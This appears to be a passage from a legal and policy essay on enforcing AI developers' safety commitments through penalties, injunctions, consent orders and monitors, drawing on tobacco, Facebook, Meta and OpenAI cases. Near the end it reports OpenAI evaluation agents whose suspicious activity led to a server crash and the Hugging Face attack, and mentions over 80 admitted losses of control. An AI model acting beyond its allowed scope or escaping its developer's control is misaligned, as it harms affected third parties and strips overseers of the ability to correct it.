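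A published promise to keep monitoring weakens the defence further. It is evidence that the developer expected some dangers to appear only in use and thought it could detect them. If the developer kept the promise, its records show what it knew and when; if not, a claimant can ask what competent monitoring would have found. OpenAI's 2025 estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning also make it hard to argue that a large developer has no way to monitor for harm.

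The promise to monitor must cover the harm at issue, however. Monitoring for people trying to build weapons doesn't show that a company could have detected a gradual rise in depression. Even monitoring for depression might show only that many users were depressed, not that the chatbot caused it. A developer that looked carefully, recorded its methods and found nothing has the strongest case that it couldn't have detected the harm, which gives honest companies some reason to make the promise and keep it.

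### Whether there should be a final deadline

California has no general statute of repose for products, but other states do. Texas sets a limit of 15 years from sale, with an exception for some diseases that develop slowly. Florida's limit is 12 years for most products, and it stops running while a manufacturer that knows of a defect actively conceals it. Nobody has settled how these laws apply to a chatbot that the company changes every few weeks and never delivers.

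Supporters of final deadlines argue that old cases are hard to try fairly because witnesses die or forget and documents disappear. The EU's recitals add that safety standards rise over time, so a court may judge an old product by knowledge its maker didn't have. Insurers also need to know when their exposure ends. Those that covered asbestos companies paid claims decades after selling the policies, and they had never priced in those costs. An insurer asked to cover a chatbot released in 2027 against claims in 2060 might refuse or charge a price that only the largest developers could pay.

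The usual reply is that a final deadline favours the products that harm people most slowly. A company would pay for injuries that its product causes in the second year, but not for the same injuries if they take 30 years to appear. Jolly had her cancer surgery 27 years after her birth, by which time even the EU's longest period would have ended. A company that finds a hidden danger would also know the date after which it could safely stay silent.

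The argument about lost evidence is weaker for AI than for pills sold in 1951, because developers can cheaply keep test results, old versions and the models themselves. The insurance argument is stronger and justifies some final limit for honest mistakes, but it does not justify protecting concealment, since insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. A fair rule for AI products would start the final period when the developer's control ends instead of at release, allow more time for injuries that develop slowly, and pause the period while the developer hides what it knows.

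## Penalties and court orders when the developer stays in business

An enforcer who sues in time and wins still has to ask the court for a remedy that will change what the developer does next. Judges rarely close a business that many people rely on, so the realistic remedies are penalties and orders that the company can survive. These work only if the company would lose more by breaking its next promise than by keeping it.

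### Why courts rarely shut a developer down

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court restated the usual federal test for a permanent injunction. Claimants must show that they face an injury money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. California makes this easier for public authorities. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if an authority will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that refusing the order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. But if the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, as a company facing closure always can, the judge has to weigh the two harms.

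The developer could also call many witnesses against a shutdown, including businesses that have built products on its models and governments that use them. OpenAI, for example, has a contract with the Pentagon, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. The coalition also values the stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, at close to $200 billion. A shutdown would wipe out most of that value. OpenAI's lawyers could even quote the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, which credits it with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy.

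Prosecutors learned from the Arthur Andersen case to be careful about charging companies. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm of obstructing justice over its client Enron. The firm gave up its licences to audit public companies and collapsed, and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005.

A court can stop part of a company's work more easily than all of it. In November 2026, four nonprofits filed a suit asking that five leading companies halt further development, which would leave today's products running, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the request. A judge would find it easier to forbid one developer from testing one kind of model until it had fixed the test environment, because hardly any customer would notice.

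### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a commitment, *F* the penalty, *p* the probability that the company ever pays it, *T* the delay in years, and *r* the company's yearly discount rate, which measures how much less a later payment matters to it. The penalty outweighs the gain only if:

pF ÷ (1 + r)^T > G

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a promised round of tests and releasing a model early. It has a one-in-five chance of paying a penalty five years later, and its discount rate is 10%. To make skipping the tests unprofitable, the penalty must exceed $50 million × 1.1^5 ÷ 0.2, or about $403 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 403 violations and win the maximum for each. Even if a court counted every day as a new violation, the breach would have to last more than a year.

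The result is very sensitive to the odds and the delay:

| Chance of paying | Delay | Smallest penalty that deters a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | $50 million |
| 80% | 1 year | $69 million |
| 20% | 1 year | $275 million |
| 40% | 5 years | $201 million |
| 20% | 5 years | $403 million |
| 20% | 20 years | $1.7 billion |
| 5% | 20 years | $6.7 billion |

In this example, doubling the chance of payment does more than bringing the penalty forward by four years. An authority with a limited budget might therefore do better to hire investigators than to press for faster trials. A legislature could also cancel the effect of delay by adding interest from the date of the breach. At 10% interest, the base penalty in the five-year case would be $250 million, however long the case took. But neither interest nor a higher cap helps once the claim has expired, which may happen after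 only a year under SB 53.

*F* should also include legal fees, private claims and lost customers, so the fine itself can be smaller than the table suggests. But shareholders pay the fine, while the managers who chose the early release may have collected their bonuses and left. The formula also assumes that somebody did the calculation. A team that forgets to run a test responds more to training and checklists than to a larger fine, though a large fine gives its employer a reason to provide them.

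### When liability is too weak

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make people careful. He compared liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the person causing harm could pay for all of it, how likely that person is to escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

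Liability deters too little when the harm could exceed the company's assets, because a company can't lose more than it has. It also deters too little when victims may never sue. Shavell wrote that this can happen when harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its source, all of which are familiar from chatbot cases. Both problems favour rules that apply before anyone is hurt. But companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and courts cost money only when something goes wrong, so Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and such rules together.

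A large AI developer can pay for most individual injuries, so the main weakness of liability for ordinary users is that the developer may never be sued, while for catastrophes it is that the damages may exceed the developer's assets. Laws like SB 53 help with both problems because they apply before any harm occurs, but a developer can still escape a penalty if the state never learns of the breach.

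Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) shows how courts could account for the chance that a company escapes liability. They would divide the harm by the probability that the company is held liable. If a breach did $100 million of harm and the company had a one-in-five chance of being held liable, it should pay $500 million when it is. Polinsky and Shavell warn against going higher, because a company that expects to pay more than the harm it does may give up products that are worth their risks. That warning matters for chatbots, which may help some ill people.

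### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

Multiplying the damages for actual harm does not work for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it, or one that leaves no functioning court. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, calls such risks uninsurable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts charge developers for these risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages when a smaller harm came close to being much worse. The claimant would not have to show malice or recklessness, which punitive damages normally require. Weil also wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, and compulsory insurance.

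Suppose a faulty safeguard creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that victims can sue over, each such accident should cost the developer an extra $10 billion, so that the expected penalty is also $100 million when the developer decides whether to fix the safeguard. A developer that expected this would have a reason to spend up to $100 million on the fix, even if no catastrophe ever happened.

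Nobody can measure the first probability, however. If the jury thought it was one in a million, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by far more than a factor of ten. The larger award could bankrupt a smaller developer, so limited assets would again be a problem, although insurance would help.

The constitutional obstacles are also serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages would be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's award mostly concerns such people. A legislature could avoid some of these limits by creating a public penalty based on risk, but the penalty would still be subject to the ban on excessive fines.

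The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need to be paired with leniency for prompt reports, as in aviation. With that addition, it suits an event like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage was modest but the same loss of control could have done much more. It does little about slow harm to chatbot users, because that harm is insurable and doesn't warn of something larger.

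### What each remedy does and how it fails

Surrender of profits is a weak deterrent on its own. If the developer in the $50 million example has a one-in-five chance of having to give back its gain, and only after five years, its expected cost today is about $6 million, so it would break the promise every time. The enforcer also has to work out which profits came from the breach. If a company released a model a month before its tests were finished, the gain might be one month's revenue or a permanent lead over a rival. Surrender of profits therefore works best as an addition to a fine.

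An injunction directly controls what a company does, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. Federal rules require the order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge shouldn't order a developer to "test its models adequately". An order to run a named evaluation before each outside release and send the results to the state within ten days would be enforceable, but it might be useless in two years if the evaluation no longer measured anything dangerous. The order needs a way to replace the test without a new lawsuit, such as a yearly review before the judge.

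Most cases end in a consent order, which the company accepts without a trial and usually without admitting anything. This is quicker, and the company can agree to measures that a judge would not have imposed. The order also gives the enforcer a specific rule to apply, so a second breach is much easier to punish than the first. In exchange, the enforcer often grants a release, which is a promise not to sue over past conduct. When harm appears late, a broad release can bar claims that nobody knew existed. An enforcer should limit the release to the conduct and injuries known on the day of signing.

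When a settlement or court order requires a company to change its practices, someone has to check that it does. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, the aircraft in two crashes that killed 346 people, under an agreement that required no outside monitor. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had failed to set up the compliance program it had promised. Appointing a monitor does not guarantee compliance, because the company normally pays the monitor and supplies most of the documents. A monitor of an AI developer would also need engineers who could run tests on the company's own systems, and people with those skills often have worked for AI developers or will later.

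Courts can order a company to publicly correct a false statement. A correction reaches people who may still be relying on the statement, but it can't help people the statement has already harmed, and companies can contest the wording for years on free-speech grounds. A chatbot developer could at least put the correction in the chat window, where users would see it.

Withdrawing or deleting a model is the closest thing to a partial shutdown. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion suits a model made from unlawfully used data better than it suits a broken safety promise, because the developer may be able to add the missing safeguard, and deletion destroys evidence that later victims may need. It also achieves little if copies of the weights are already public. Users may also object.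 When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for subscribers within days. Instead of requiring deletion, a court could order the developer to take the model out of service and keep a sealed copy.

The least burdensome order forbids the developer to weaken a commitment without notice. SB 53 lets developers give notice up to 30 days after a change, but an order could require it 30 days before, which would give the authority time to object and employees time to speak up. The developer could still announce that it was dropping a safeguard, wait a month and drop it, or leave the text alone and apply it more loosely. For the few safeguards that matter most, the order should require the authority's agreement before the developer weakens them.

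### The tobacco companies: fifty years between promise and judgment

On 4 January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were injurious, that people's health was "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and that they would pay for research into smoking and health. The statement closely resembled a modern published safety commitment, and the companies made it voluntarily after scientists had begun to link smoking to lung cancer.

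The federal government sued the tobacco companies for fraud in 1999 under RICO, a racketeering law. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), 52 years after the Frank Statement, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, and that the research program they had promised served largely to maintain doubt about those dangers.

The US government had asked for $280 billion in past profits from the tobacco companies. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the part of RICO it sued under allows only orders that "prevent and restrain" future violations, so the government could not recover the money. Judge Kessler could order the companies to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", to publish internal documents and to print corrections. She concluded that she could not make them fund a national program to help smokers quit, because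 that would repair past harm. The companies then litigated the wording of the corrections, which first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017 and on signs in shops in 2023.

Even the full $280 billion would have been a weak threat in 1954. At a 10% discount rate, a payment that size 52 years away is worth about $2 billion, before accounting for the chance of never having to pay. An enforcer dealing with slow harm therefore can't rely on a distant judgment, however large, to influence today's decision. It also has to check whether its statute permits only forward-looking orders, because a company that lied for decades and then stopped would have a good argument that there is nothing left to prevent.

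In 1998 the tobacco companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over the first 25 years. The payments depend on cigarette sales, so the states gained a financial interest in the companies' success. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over light cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and dozens of state attorneys general supported a smaller bond. A state that settles with an AI developer for payments over many years could gain a similar interest in the developer's success.

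### Facebook: a consent order and its breach

In 2012 the FTC finalized a consent order against Facebook. The agency had accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook paid no money, but it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy controls, to get users' consent before overriding their settings, and to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years.

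The assessments failed. In 2015 Facebook learned that a quiz app had passed data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Yet the accounting firm PwC, in its assessment covering the two years to February 2017, found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public learned the scale of the problem in March 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Assessors at the time could rely heavily on what the company's managers told them, and if they reviewed only whether a privacy program existed, they could miss what was happening to the data.

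The order still mattered, because without it the FTC could not have fined Facebook for deception. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of the previous year's revenue. A new 20-year order required Facebook's board to form an independent privacy committee and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter. He would be personally liable for a false certification. The new order also barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's word and let the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

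Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change Facebook's business model and that it shielded executives by releasing the company and its officers from all claims under the 2012 order that the FTC already knew about. Facebook's shares rose when news of the settlement leaked. That may mean the fine was too small to matter, or only that investors had feared harsher terms.

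In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order too, and proposed to tighten it. Meta disputed the allegation, which drew on gaps that the new assessor had found. The stricter rules for assessors therefore appear to have produced better evidence, but they had not made Meta comply to the FTC's satisfaction.

The Facebook case suggests that, for AI developers, the choice of assessor deserves as much attention as the size of the penalty. Seven years passed between the order and the penalty, and the formula gives very large sums for delays that long.

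### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial over harm to young users. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) says the four states at trial were seeking roughly $200 billion. TechRadar's opinion piece *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* puts the potential cost of losing at $1.4 trillion, enough to bankrupt the company. Neither side had much reason to want Meta to go bankrupt.

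Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion only if TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks and each contribute a matching amount. Scientific American reports the maximum as $18 billion. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gives a lower maximum for what the states and territories receive. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in equal yearly amounts, each will be about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. At a 10% discount rate, these payments are worth about $7.8 billion today. Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day.

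The required changes to Meta's products may matter more than the money. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 am, no notifications during school hours, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An outsider with access to the logs could check that figure, which is not true of most promises to keep teenagers safe.

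An independent auditor with wide access to information will check compliance, report regularly, and be able to take concerns directly to the attorneys general, which PwC's assessments of Facebook did not provide for in the same way. The settling states will also monitor Meta. Meta accepted an order against further misleading statements about its safety features. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the court entered the judgment the day the parties filed it, so the deadlines run from 27 August, and that Meta conceded nothing. Because the terms are part of a judgment, the states can go back to the judge if Meta breaks them, without having to prove that a child was hurt.

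The condition on the last $5.3 billion is unusual because it depends on what Meta's rivals do, not on whether Meta obeys, so it is no use as a penalty. It does address the complaint Anthropic made when it dropped its pause commitment, that a company can't be careful if its rivals aren't. Some of Meta's own duties also become stricter if its rivals join: the daily limit falls to one hour, and the block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. An AI settlement could do the same, with a basic safeguard that applies at once and a stricter one that applies when competitors accept it. But the states can only pressure Google and TikTok by threatening to sue them, and Calvert notes that both companies may decline to take part.

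Calvert also relays the criticism that the settlement amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", and that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. The second point means that a consent order can achieve things a legislature can't, but also that officials and a company's lawyers settled rules for millions of teenagers in private. Publishing the full terms and having a judge review them partly addresses that concern.

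Others think the settlement is too lenient on Meta. New Mexico, which had already won at trial against Meta, did not join the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the deal doesn't go as far as what his state had secured on its own (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). TechRadar doubts that anyone can enforce the changes. That is a fair worry about age checks, since teenagers lie about their age, but a weaker one about notifications and filters. Meta's obligations also end after ten years. The settlement is only three months old, so there is no record yet of whether it works.

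### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has already made safety commitments directly to authorities that can take it to court. It began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose it in return for a list of commitments.

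The most important ones concern who decides about safety:

- The corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the charity's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information.
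- The corporation must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

California also gets 21 days' written notice before the charity agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a material cut in the charity's rights. It gets quarterly meetings with senior managers and advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a similar promise to give advance notice of significant governance changes. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

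These are stronger than most published commitments. OpenAI can't amend the California memorandum alone, because ending it takes the written consent of both sides. The memorandum also has no expiry date, which makes it better suited to harm that may appear late than Meta's ten-year term. OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes, so the state would not have to argue about whether it could sue there.

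The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, but damages would be hard to calculate because the state itself would have lost nothing. Several of the promises are also hard to break. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", and almost any measure would satisfy that promise. The safety committee can halt a release but has no duty to do so. Directors must consider only the mission, so proving a breach would take evidence of their reasons, from board minutes, emails or testimony.

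There is some evidence that the committee does its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had held up other releases, and that it had met no resistance. It isn't clear when this happened, and the committee is older than the memorandum, so these events may be too.

The Hugging Face attack was the first hard test. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the attack. The committee's members are part-time directors,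 and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it is not a neutral judge, but at its next quarterly meeting California can ask what the committee knew.

Neither attorney general appears to have invoked the undertakings in court. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether OpenAI was keeping the undertakings, according to the Economic Security Project. California's November suit rests on consumer-protection and nuisance law instead. Delaware has subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*) but has not publicly accused the company of breaking its promises to the state.

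California's lawsuit could still supply evidence that OpenAI's directors considered something other than the mission. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state would have most of the proof it needs if it showed that the directors themselves made that choice. Showing only that engineers rushed would not be enough, because the undertaking binds the directors.

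The suit also gives California a chance to repair the memorandum. A settlement could move the safety commitments into a consent judgment, where a breach would be contempt, and add a fixed penalty with interest from the date of the breach. It could also require an auditor to report to the state, as Meta's auditor will, and require OpenAI to provide staff for the safety committee. OpenAI would want a release from claims in return. The state could grant one for the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has admitted to, provided OpenAI first hands over the full list. The state could keep its claims over anything the company left out.
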